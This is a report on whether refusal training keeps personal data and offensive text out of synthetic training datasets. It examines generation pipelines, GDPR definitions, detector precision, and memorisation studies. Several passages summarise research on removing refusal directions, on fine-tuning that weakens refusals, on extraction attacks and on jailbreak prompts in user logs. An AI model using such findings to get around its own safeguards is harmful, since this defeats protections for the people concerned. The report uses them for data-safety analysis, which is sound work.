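# Personal data and offensive content in synthetic datasets made by refusal-trained models

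## Refusal-trained teachers, synthetic datasets and the content at issue

A synthetic dataset is one in which a language model wrote some or all of the text. Developers use these datasets mainly to train other models, and they often release them for others to use. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and a model trained on that text is called the student. Most current teachers have had refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests that count as harmful under its developer's policy, such as requests for racist jokes or a stranger's home address. Some dataset creators infer that text from such a teacher needs little or no checking for personal data or hateful language.

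Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, came close to stating that inference outright. They published 146,856 samples for testing whether models can spot invented facts in a conversation. They also filled in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire that, like a dataset card, documents a dataset's origin, contents, limits and intended use. They answered that the data might offend people, since some dialogues deal with "big events", but added, "we believe our dataset's offensiveness to be minimal". Their reason was that the text came from public seed datasets and widely used language models such as GPT-4. They also reported that the dialogues name individuals and may touch on religious beliefs and political opinions, and that they had not cleaned the data.

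A model's wide use does not in itself make its text safe, so the argument needs another premise. The most likely one seems to be that refusal training makes popular chat models decline to write abuse, so their text should contain little of it. Even if that is true, it does not keep people's names out of the text.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2*, a November 2026 paper on calendar arithmetic by researchers at the universities of Isfahan, Oxford and Tehran, is more cautious. One of its test sets, HumanTime-500, consists of 500 short problems about scheduling, logs and deadlines. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro wrote them as fiction, without using any real user's messages. That is about as favourable a case as one could design, but the researchers still warn that "synthetic generation does not automatically guarantee the absence of sensitive or inappropriate content". They recommend screening for names, exact addresses and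 telephone numbers, as well as human review. Yet they also state flatly that the dataset contains no personally identifiable information. Three people reviewed the items, but the review described in the paper concerned plausibility and correct answers, so this claim seems to rest mostly on the method of generation.

Papers still commonly assume that data contains nothing sensitive because it is synthetic. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) answers a checklist question about safeguards by saying that they do not apply, because the data is synthetic and involves nothing sensitive. That dataset may well contain nothing sensitive, but being synthetic does not guarantee it.

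### How a model learns to refuse, and how its text reaches a student

A developer first trains a network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every position, adjusting the network's numerical weights slightly after each error. This pre-training produces a model with no particular habit of refusing. It can plausibly continue almost any text, including recipes, contact pages, obituaries and forum quarrels, because the training text contained all of these.

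Refusal training comes after pre-training and uses far less text. The developer trains the model on example conversations in which an assistant politely refuses harmful requests. Developers usually also use preference feedback, in which people or another model compare two answers and training makes the preferred one more probable. The conversation set in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, has 300,000 single-turn examples, of which 90% start from general prompts and 10% from safety prompts. The paper's recipe also changes pre-training. A classifier scores each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the model trains on every document scored 3 or above together with a written reflection on its content.

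Refusal training mostly shapes how a model replies to requests that look harmful. "Write a realistic complaint letter to a shop" does not look harmful, and nothing in the training directly addresses whether the letter names a real shop manager. The model may also still be able to reproduce particular passages of its training data (memorisation).

The teacher's refusals also differ from what a dataset creator needs. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents software for generating data to fit a written policy, lists as one difficulty that a model asked for "unsafe" examples produces text reflecting its own alignment instead of the policy, and that the examples are often benign. This supports the inference, since it means that refusal training changes what a teacher writes, even on request. But the teacher follows its developer's standards, which doesn't help a creator whose policy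 is stricter or otherwise different.

A program sends the teacher thousands or millions of prompts and stores each prompt with its response as a row, or example, in the dataset. The creator filters the rows and publishes them. Whoever trains the student then trains it to predict the teacher's text token by token, so a phone number in a response is a training target like the text around it. Training can treat prompts differently. The fine-tuning runs in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, for example, count prediction errors only on the answer. A phone number in the user's prompt would then not be a target, though anyone who downloads the dataset could still read it.

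### Five ways of generating the data

The word "synthetic" covers several procedures, and they differ a good deal in how much human-written text the teacher has in front of it.

| Way of generating | What the teacher works from | One-line example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | A description of the task | "Write a message from someone who missed a call because the clocks changed." |
| Seed text | Existing text, as a starting point for something new | "Here is an English question about tax returns. Write one like it for a reader in Italy." |
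| Rewriting | A real document, to reproduce in altered form | "Rewrite this email thread without its private details." |
| Both turns | An instruction to invent the user as well as the assistant | "Write a tenant's question about a deposit, then answer it." |
| Fine-tuning on private records | A short cue, plus whatever the model learned from the records | "Write a discharge letter", sent to a model that a hospital has trained on its own letters |

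HumanTime-500 is a bare-instruction dataset. The teacher receives no personal records, so a real person could appear in the output only through the teacher's training, the wording of the instruction or coincidence.

Outside text enters the pipeline through seeds. A seed is any human-written or earlier model-written text that the teacher receives as a starting point for a new row. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual collection of instruction data, uses English prompts as seeds for Italian and German. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B writes culturally appropriate questions in the new language, then writes safe responses to them. For another part of the collection, team members wrote harmful requests by hand and the same model supplied safe answers. Even if every one of those answers were a proper refusal, each row would still open with text that a filter for offensive content should catch.

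Rewriting keeps the teacher closest to real material. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) calls the product "grounded" synthetic data because each output is anchored to a real example. It formally defines the task as taking a real document *x* and producing a version *y* that satisfies some criterion, such as containing no private facts, while keeping the distance between *x* and *y* as small as possible. Keeping *y* close to *x* preserves the variety of real text, which is the method's attraction, but it also means that a private detail the teacher fails to recognise will probably survive.

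When the model writes both turns, it also invents the user. The dialogue dataset SODA, which *Multi-SFT* extends, starts from small statements of social common sense in a knowledge graph. A model expands each statement into a short story, which becomes the prompt for a dialogue. For the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, Mistral-Small-3.1 wrote 12,000 dialogues per language. This pipeline uses both seed text and both-turns generation, and pipelines often combine methods this way. There is less to trigger a refusal here than in ordinary chat, because the model receives only a harmless request to write a conversation, and anything the invented user says is part of that task.

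Unlike the other cases, fine-tuning on private records puts the sensitive text in the teacher's weights before anyone writes a prompt. If the hospital's model produces a letter that matches a real patient, either the model memorised that patient's data or the match is a phantom disclosure. A phantom disclosure is a match that would have occurred even if the hospital had never used that patient's data, because many letters about a common operation on a 70-year-old look alike.

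### Personal data, and why it is wider than PII

The usual legal definition of personal data comes from Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR: "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone could pick them out "directly or indirectly", for example from a name, an identification number, location data, an online username, or facts about their body, health, finances, culture or social position.

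Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the technology available. If those means would not identify anyone, the information is anonymous and falls outside the rules. Because technology improves, a description in a dataset that stays online for years may be too vague to trace at release but easy to trace later.

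The GDPR does not cover the personal data of dead people, although member states may set their own rules (recital 27, in Alston & Bird's *GDPR*, a law firm's pocket edition). The definition of personal data is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed an amendment under which data that could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and talks between the institutions were waiting for the European Parliament to settle its position.

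Automatic tools look for something narrower. Personally identifying information, or PII, here means strings such as names, emails, phone numbers and ID numbers. The commercial service against which Jiang and colleagues compared their method is typical: it has a separate detector for each category, and most of the detectors rely on fixed patterns and trigger words. Now take this sentence, with the name of a real small island filled in:

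> The head teacher of the island's only school has asked to retire early because of a bad back.

A sentence about the health of an island's head teacher may contain no name, number or address for a PII detector to find. It is still personal data, because everyone on the island knows who the head teacher is. A detector can also flag PII in text that contains no personal data. If a teacher model makes up "Dorian Wexcombe, 555-0142" and no such person exists, the detector will correctly report a name and a phone number, but the row contains no personal data.

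Information does not have to be secret to count as personal data. *It's All Training* (2026) describes students trained on a fully synthetic corpus, and gives the corpus's use of encyclopedic sources rather than scraped web pages as a reason to expect little misuse. That may be right, but an encyclopedia entry on a living politician still consists of personal data. Whether a creator may publish it is a separate legal question.

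Information can be personal data even if it is false. Luo and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write plausible falsehoods for part of their dataset, and it produced 36,714 of them. If one of them concerns a named living person, it is still information relating to that person. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *What is personal data?* that the concept is broad and that it is sometimes unclear whether a given item falls under it, so dataset creators should expect borderline rows.

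### Offensive content depends on a stated list

Offensive content has no comparable existing definition. In this report, it means hateful, abusive, demeaning or sexually explicit text, as defined by a list of categories that the dataset's creator writes down. Without the list, two reviewers can disagree about a row without either being wrong.

Even with a list, the label depends on a sentence's context as well as its words. "People over seventy are hopeless with computers" is demeaning as an assistant's answer to a question about buying a laptop for a grandmother, and a student model trained on it may learn to talk that way. The same sentence could be the user's message in a row where the response politely disagrees. It could also be an example labelled "age stereotype" in a dataset for training a detector, where the creator wanted it and deleting it would damage the data.

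Some synthetic datasets contain offensive content on purpose. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) covers several model-written collections whose contents range from explicit slurs to coded language and microaggressions, including offensive Korean text and toxic prompts in 22 Indic languages. It also covers ParaFusion, a set of 3.5 million paraphrases whose makers filtered out offensive content, so a slur there is a defect, while in the Korean set it is part of the intended content. The survey is evidence that models can write thoroughly offensive text when someone wants them to, but it does not settle how often a refusal-trained teacher produces such text when nobody intends it.

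### Recall and precision

A detector's recall is the share of bad items that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad.

For example, a dataset might have ten rows, of which only rows 1 to 4 contain personal data. If a detector flags rows 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9, it finds three of the four rows with personal data, so its recall is 75%. Three of its five flags are correct, so its precision is 60%. Row 4 would remain in the released dataset. Someone would have to check rows 7 and 9 unnecessarily, or the dataset would lose them if the creator deletes flagged rows without reading them.

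It is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. If four of ten rows are bad, flagging all ten gives a recall of 100% but a precision of only 40%. A fair test therefore needs harmless items that resemble bad ones. Jiang and colleagues built such items by taking the digits of a made-up ID number and reusing them in a second sentence, for example as a scientific measurement. Flagging or rewriting the measurement counts as a false positive and lowers the tool's precision.

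Precision also depends on how rare the bad rows are. The detector above wrongly flagged two of six clean rows. At the same error rates, on 1,000 rows with only four bad ones, it would still find three of the four but would also flag about 332 of the 996 clean rows. Precision would fall from 60% to under 1%, and a reviewer would have to read about 335 rows to find three bad ones.

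## What refusal training prevents and what it leaves in the model

Refusal training makes rows with personal data or offensive content rarer in a synthetic dataset, because the teacher model declines to write some of them. However, it does not add a step that checks the finished text for phone numbers or slurs, and it does not erase what the model memorised in pre-training.

### Three requests to the same teacher

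If a dataset creator asks a refusal-trained model for the home address of a named private person, the model will very probably decline, because the request resembles those it was trained to refuse. The resulting dataset row contains a polite apology, but the person's name is still in the prompt.

The creator next asks for a realistic email from a customer whose parcel has not arrived. The model has no reason to refuse. Such emails end with a name and often include an order number, a phone number or a delivery address, so the model supplies them. It generates the phone number like the rest of the email, by repeatedly choosing a probable next token, without checking whether the number belongs to anyone. Most of these details will be invented, but a few may match a real person's, either by chance or because the model memorized them in training.

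Finally, the creator asks for an encyclopedia entry on a living politician. The model rightly answers this too, and the entry gives the politician's date of birth, career and perhaps a marriage or an illness. All of this is personal data, and some of it may be wrong. Refusal training was never meant to stop the email or the encyclopedia entry, but those are the rows where the model itself writes the identifying details.

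Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe the same limitation in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, writing that refusal training "emphasizes when to refuse rather than what constitutes unsafe output". They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two questions seeking the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with blunter wording.

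OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, scores the model's own answers instead. During reinforcement learning, one automatic grader scores each answer's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. A severe violation has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A borderline answer with *s* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.8 has a reward of 0.4.

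This is closer to what a dataset creator needs, because it concerns the text that the model writes. But the scoring happens during training, not each time someone uses the model. It also applies to safety-related prompts, which are sorted into categories such as privacy or erotic content, each with its own written policy. A request for a customer email presumably isn't one of these prompts, and a made-up phone number in the answer probably wouldn't break any policy anyway.

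### What changes inside the model

Several groups have looked for refusal inside models. Their results suggest that refusal depends on a fairly small part of the network and leaves most of the model's other abilities in place.

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change across such a list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one such direction to a model's internal state made it refuse harmless instructions, and that removing the direction suppressed refusals. Researchers have since disputed whether a single direction is enough, but they agree that refusal depends on specific internal features that they can manipulate.

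In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights that cause refusals. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one had safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other. In one pair, copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, produced refusals on 19, 17 and 27 of 30 harmful prompts in three test sets. Copying the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, produced only 5, 2 and 10. Copying the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse harmless requests, 11 out of 30 in one test. The test sets were small, and the researchers had selected prompts on which the two models disagreed, so the results are better evidence of where refusal is located than of how strong it is.

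Models can refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that had only been through pre-training and found that they already refused between 16% and 48% of the harmful queries in one test set. In each model, a set of components making up under 1% of the parameters could produce refusals alone. Switching these components off almost eliminated refusals. On a separate set of harmful requests, it raised compliance from between 33% and 48% to between 88% and 91%, so the rest of each model could evidently still write the harmful text. Safety training then gradually changed which components produced refusals. The switching-off experiment used models without safety training, so it is only indirect evidence about a finished chat model.

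In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight finished chat models, using ordinary data such as general instructions, coding tasks, school mathematics and medical questions. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The researchers tested whether these versions could no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or still could and answered anyway. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the distinction from each original model's internal state, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, where earlier work had located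 refusal, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. So the weakened models still contained information about harm, but it had less effect on their answers. Cao and colleagues caution that probes detect information in a model's internal state but don't show whether the model uses it.

Fine-tuning a teacher before generating data, for example to make it write in a particular format, can weaken its refusals even when the training examples are harmless. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests as released. After 200 training steps on 1,600 harmless examples of general instructions or code, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the data and the random seed. The same amount of training on school mathematics left its refusals intact. A creator who has fine-tuned a teacher should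 test its refusals again before relying on them.

Safety training can also make ordinary text milder, which supports the inference that a refusal-trained teacher writes little abuse. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of training on preference feedback, lowered toxicity through many small shifts across the feed-forward layers. Dampening the neurons most closely tied to toxic text explained only 2.5% to 24% of the effect. Such widespread changes could affect the tone of answers that contain no refusal, but they give no comparable reason to expect fewer names or phone numbers.

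### Copied text in answers to harmless prompts

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest measurement of what chat models copy when nobody is trying to make them do so. The researchers sent 3,696 harmless prompts to versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The prompts covered 15 tasks, including short stories, travel blogs, recommendation letters, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. Models sometimes refused, for instance to write a book review on copyright grounds, and the researchers discarded most of these refusals. Their figures therefore describe the text a teacher writes when it does not refuse.

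The developers had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of public web text as a stand-in. They counted a string as copied if it was at least 50 characters long and appeared in that text exactly, and they discounted overlap with the prompt. A text's overlap rate is the share of its characters that lie in copied strings. For example, a 400-character letter with one copied stretch of 60 characters has an overlap rate of 15%.

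Average overlap rates ran from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Longer copies were much rarer, with about 2.5% of texts containing a copied string of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. In a dataset of a million rows, roughly 25,000 would contain a 100-character copy and 100 would contain a 1,000-character copy. These estimates assume that the dataset creator's prompts resemble the study's, and the type of prompt made a large difference. The web collection ended in March 2022, so copies of anything newer will have been missed.

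Expository writing, which explains or describes facts, had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, depending on the model. Encyclopedia articles had the highest average, over 27%, while half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts contained no copied string. The request for an entry on a living politician is therefore the type of task that led to the most copying.

Some overlap is unavoidable, since people also reuse common phrases. To measure this, Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 short stories, 1,000 explanations and 4,388 film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The median human text had an overlap rate of zero in every group, whereas the models' medians reached 7.5%. Human film reviews still averaged over 7% because a small number were plagiarized. The researchers checked the 135 reviews with the most overlap and found that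 122 were copies of other reviews.

To separate memorisation from stock phrasing, the researchers also asked the models for news articles about real events, with 20 prompts about events before the models' training cut-off and 20 about later ones. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which the models could have read about. Newspaper clichés should be about equally common in both groups, so most of the gap probably comes from memorisation. The researchers found similar rates of copying in about 73,000 real conversations between users and somewhat older models.

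Most of the copied strings are not personal data. Many are idioms, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". For six of nine models, the longest copied string contained code. Claude 3 Haiku copied 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. The longest string copied by Claude 3 Opus was 1,170 characters from Wikipedia's entry on black holes.

Quotations are more of a problem. When writing news articles, the models reproduced statements that real people had made to the press, sometimes attributing them to the wrong person or to no one. If a model attributes a quotation to the wrong living person, the row contains false personal data about that person. But Aerni and colleagues did not count names, addresses or phone numbers, so their percentages do not measure how often personal data appears.

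They also tried telling the models to write entirely original text. This lowered the average overlap rate of the Llama models from around 16% to around 6%, but copied strings of 600 to 700 characters still occurred. Some providers also had checks on output that were separate from refusal training. Gemini 1.5's API sometimes returned a "recitation" error, and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. The researchers judged that such checks could not catch every copy.

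### Later measurements

The most similar later studies each change something important, so none of them simply updates the 2024 figures. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three base models, which had been through pre-training but not refusal training. The largest was OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters. They compared the models' output with the complete training data, which is possible only when a developer publishes it, and looked for copied runs of at least 50 tokens (roughly 150 to 200 characters).

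| What the model received | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close in subject to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a real training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Without a prompt, most of the long copies were licences, code and other boilerplate that occurs many times in the training data. Prompts made of everyday sentences more often produced copies of Bible passages and reading-comprehension texts. The ranges show that copying depends strongly on the input, so a low rate for one set of prompts does not guarantee a low rate for another.

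A creator who asks for ten variations of every row also gives the model ten chances to produce a long copy. When the researchers generated ten continuations of each everyday sentence, between 3.3% and 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long copy. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying these rates to chat models, since later training could raise or lower them.

An audit in *Mimir* (2026) was more reassuring. Mimir is a reasoning model with fewer than two billion parameters, trained on data that its developers had permission to use. The auditors gave it 1,000 everyday prompts in Danish and English and compared the output with about 141 million training documents. They found copies of 50 tokens or more from only two of them. But Mimir is much smaller than most teacher models, and larger models tend to memorise more.

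*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, had models including OpenAI's current GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol write papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data. The researchers searched for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and concluded that the models had not reproduced the originals. The matches included titles the models had been given and a standard reference to a well-known paper. This is encouraging for current chat models, but the search compared each generated paper only with its source and, for contrast, one unrelated paper, so it would have missed text copied from elsewhere on the web.

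### Memorised text that ordinary use does not reveal

A chat model can contain a great deal of memorised text even when tests find almost none. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI had trained to behave as a helpful assistant and to decline some requests. When tested with methods that had worked on earlier models, it appeared 50 times more private than any of them. The researchers then found a way to make it abandon its usual chat behaviour, after which it produced training text 150 times as often as in normal use. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, using a method specific to that model. They concluded that the training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

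Openly available chat models gave a similar result two years later. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) retrained three Llama chat models to weaken their safety training, then generated 500 outputs from each. They found runs of 50 tokens that exactly matched public training data in 2.8% to 6.0% of outputs. Methods without this retraining, and an older retraining method, recovered exact copies in at most 1.4% of outputs and often in none.

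Neither study shows how often copied text appears in synthetic datasets, because no dataset creator would prompt a teacher model in these ways. But they do show that finding no copied text in a few thousand ordinary answers is weak evidence about what the model has memorised.

Ko and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the Llama models on ordinary questions with correct answers before attacking it. Exact copies appeared in 0.7% of outputs, compared with 1.2% without any fine-tuning, but near-copies with up to five changed tokens rose from 1.8% to 3.6%. These percentages are based on a handful of outputs each, so it is uncertain whether harmless fine-tuning of a teacher makes memorised text easier to extract, although it can clearly weaken refusals.

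### Personal details that a model guesses

Memorised personal data may be rarer than extraction studies suggest. Suppose a researcher gives a model the name Marta Quillfeather, asks for her email address, and gets her first and last names, joined by a dot, at Gmail. If the address is correct, it looks like a leak, even though the prompt contained nearly all of it and anyone could have guessed the rest.

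In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reported leakage works like this. (This Luo did not lead the *HalluDial* paper.) For each email address or phone number, they divided the length of the longest string it shared with the prompt by the length of the whole address or number. A score of 0.9 means nine-tenths of the answer was already in the prompt. They then tested three models across 32 languages on contact details from the models' own training data.

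The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, exactly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given the 100 tokens that preceded them in the training text. The average score for these successes was 0.90 for email addresses and 0.85 for phone numbers. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax number or extension. When the researchers counted only cases with a score below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. They concluded that most reported leakage of PII reflects cues in the prompt rather than memorisation.

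That is a serious objection to treating every correct email address as memorized, but it is less decisive for current teacher models because the tested models were fairly small and had no refusal training. The largest model also produced 2,074 real phone numbers and 140 real email addresses without cues, in response to generic requests for lists of contact details. These were a very small share of what it generated, and some were public addresses, such as those beginning with "info@".

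The result is also less reassuring for someone releasing a dataset than for someone studying memorization. Luo, Chen and colleagues found that models given strong cues could complete contact details that were never in their training data. A guessed address can therefore belong to a real person, which makes the match a phantom disclosure. If a creator's prompts contain real names, as seeds often do, they give the model the kind of cue that makes such guesses succeed.

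### What refusals do buy

Chat models trained to refuse comply with openly harmful requests much less often than pre-trained models do. As released, seven of the eight chat models that Cao and colleagues tested complied with between 0.7% and 7.3% of harmful requests, and the eighth, Ministral-8B, complied with 24.3%. The pre-trained models in Yu and colleagues' study complied with 33% to 48%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts.

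OpenAI's figures cover hate and privacy more directly. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, including requests for hate speech and for other people's private information. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 in every category they examined, and 10 percentage points more often on prompts with clearly malicious intent. Both models had safety training, so the comparison shows the improvement from one method to the next, not the full benefit of safety training. It is still good evidence that a recent teacher will write fewer openly hateful answers and less often help look up private people.

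How much refusal training helps a dataset depends on the prompts. Suppose a creator has a million prompts, of which 2,000 openly ask for abuse or for a stranger's details. A teacher model that complies with 40% of these would write 800 bad responses, and one that complies with 2% would write 40. If another 300,000 prompts ask the model to write customer emails, letters or short biographies, both teachers would answer nearly all of them, including names and contact details where the format calls for them.

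## Tracing where personal or offensive text enters the pipeline

A review before release starts with a list of everything that shaped the dataset's rows, including the instructions and any examples in them, seed text, documents, private records, persona descriptions, and whatever the teacher learned in training. For each input, the reviewer asks who wrote it, whether anyone has already cleaned it, what personal or offensive text it could contain, and whether the published rows include it word for word.

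The last question matters because a refusal changes only the response, and the prompt may go out with the dataset too.

### Prompts from real users

Real conversations are attractive seeds because people ask chatbots for a very wide range of things. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million of them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users needed no account but had to accept a data-sharing agreement before chatting. They could not consent on behalf of the other people they wrote about, such as a colleague named in a pasted email.

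The researchers removed PII automatically before release. They used Microsoft's Presidio, a PII detection framework, along with spaCy, a library that can recognise names in text, and their own rules. These tools searched for names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses in ten or more languages. The researchers also replaced each user's IP address with a hash, a code that hides the address but is the same each time the address appears. They acknowledged that someone could use the hashes and browser details to link one user's conversations. For example, a person who mentions their town in one chat and their job in another might be identifiable only when the two chats are linked.

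In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) then looked for what the cleaning had missed. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per hashed address, and ran Microsoft Azure's PII detector on them. It covered more than 20 categories, including people's names, organisations, web addresses and bank details. The researchers checked the results by hand and dropped categories with many errors, such as national ID numbers. Separately, they used GPT-4 to label each conversation by task and sensitive topic. In hand checks of 20 conversations per label, its accuracy averaged 89% for tasks and 87% for the topics they kept.

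The detector found PII in over 70% of the queries. The rate was 48% for translation requests and 16% for code editing, two tasks where the researchers had expected little PII. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic outside the usual PII categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. GPT-4 labeled 8.7% of conversations "hobbies and habits", 4.1% "healthcare", and 0.7% "politics and religion".

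The 70% figure is not the share of queries containing personal data. Most of the detections were names of people or organisations, and an organisation's name does not by itself identify a person. Many of the personal names came from stories and role-play, so they may be fictional. The detector also mistook some code for web addresses.

Email, street and IP addresses were among the rarest categories, but almost all of these labels were correct, and many of the addresses belonged to real people. The researchers also found a real passport number in a category they had dropped because of its high error rate. The strings labelled as international bank account numbers were all mislabelled, but most were access tokens, which work like passwords for online services.

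A second pass with a PII detector would also have missed some sensitive conversations. For many sensitive topics, the detector flagged only a minority of conversations. One user's message about feeling lonely while their parents divorced is sensitive but contains no name or number. Such a message becomes personal data if someone can work out who wrote it, for instance by linking it to the user's other chats.

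WildChat also contains a good deal of offensive text. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of chatbot responses as toxic, and most of the flagged user messages were sexual. Zhao and colleagues used one of these classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool, to compare several datasets. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.01% in Alpaca, a dataset whose prompts were written by a model. For responses, the figures were 5.18% and 0.02%. This supports the view that model-written text contains little abuse when no real user is involved, but creators cannot expect the same of a dataset built on real users' prompts.

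Some of those prompts are jailbreaks, which people write to get around refusals. Zhao and colleagues found almost 10,000 uses of seven jailbreaks circulating online. Depending on the jailbreak, the classifiers flagged between 16% and 71% of the responses. Newer models probably resist these particular prompts better, but a creator who reuses unfiltered user messages will still send the teacher some jailbreaks.

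### Reusing the prompts in a new dataset

Two years later, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* built a set of 300,000 conversations, taking 270,000 of the prompts from WildChat and 30,000 from two collections of safety prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a new response to every prompt.

The project used only opening messages that were in English and non-toxic. It also gave the teacher a hint about each prompt's harm category, so that adversarial prompts would be less likely to fool it. Both precautions concern harmful content. The paper's description of building the dataset mentions no new check for personal data, so the project seems to have relied on WildChat's own cleaning for that.

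The teacher wrote only the responses, and the prompts make up nearly half of the dataset's 145 million tokens. The student's training counted prediction errors only on the responses, but the project released the prompts too.

None of this shows that personal data reached the new dataset. *Trust No Bot* examined a different sample, and the toxicity filter will have removed some of the sexual conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues also told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples before publishing, so later versions may contain fewer of them.

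How a project samples the conversations also affects what the resulting set contains. In the sample with one conversation per address, requests for explanations were the most common task. Without that limit, story-writing was the most common, because a few heavy users asked for so many stories. A set drawn without the limit would probably contain more fictional names. Multiplying 270,000 by 70% would therefore not give a valid estimate. The audit is a good reason to search the new set's prompts directly, which is possible because they are public.

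*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept more of the original conversations. It built 20,281 preference pairs, each a better and a worse response to the same prompt, from chats in which users had shown whether they were satisfied. The prompt was the whole conversation up to the response in question, and averaged 929 tokens. OpenAI's moderation tool removed some conversations. When GPT-4 wrote the better responses, its instructions included the sentence "The response should be safe". This could make the new response safer, but the user's earlier messages stayed in the row unchanged.

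Each row also includes GPT-4's summary of the user's preferences. Most summaries may describe harmless preferences, such as a liking for short answers, but Shi and colleagues recognised that some users wanted explicit content. If someone could identify such a user from the conversation, the summary would also be personal data. A reviewer who checks only prompts and responses would miss these summaries.

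### Relying on the previous publisher

Creators sometimes state that they leave the handling of personal data to others. SK Telecom masks personal details in the text it collects itself to train a large Korean language model, mainly by replacing email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. It uses public datasets as distributed, "since their publishers already apply their own PII handling" (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

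The public datasets include Nemotron-CC v2.1, NVIDIA's collection of English web text, and the multilingual FineWeb2. In the first stage of training, English web text, mostly from Nemotron-CC, supplied 3.68 trillion tokens, and SK Telecom's own collection of Korean web pages supplied 1.12 trillion. Most of the web text was therefore probably cleaned by others, not by SK Telecom.

There is a reasonable case for not filtering the data again, since processing trillions of tokens is expensive and every extra pass will damage some harmless text. But "PII handling" could mean anything from a simple search for email addresses to a careful audit. WildChat's publishers used several tools to handle PII, and a different detector still found real people's contact details.

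A.X K2's training set contains some synthetic text but is not a synthetic dataset. The same assumption, that the original publisher checked the data, is just as tempting for someone who builds a synthetic dataset from public prompts. Anyone who reuses that dataset may then assume that its creator checked the prompts. To avoid this, a creator can record which version of each public source they used, what its publisher removed and how, and whether anyone has audited the result. If the record contains only "cleaned by the publisher", the creator should at least check a sample.

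### Documents, private records and personas

Refusals rarely keep private details out of rewritten documents, because a request to rewrite a letter or remove its private details looks legitimate. Even when the teacher model refuses, the original document may remain in another column of the dataset.

The same problem arises when a creator puts a private record in the prompt as a model for something fictional. Suppose a hospital gives the teacher a real discharge letter and asks for an invented one like it. The teacher might write:

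> Mr Alder, 71, a retired ferry captain, came to us after falling on the harbour slipway during the lifeboat parade.

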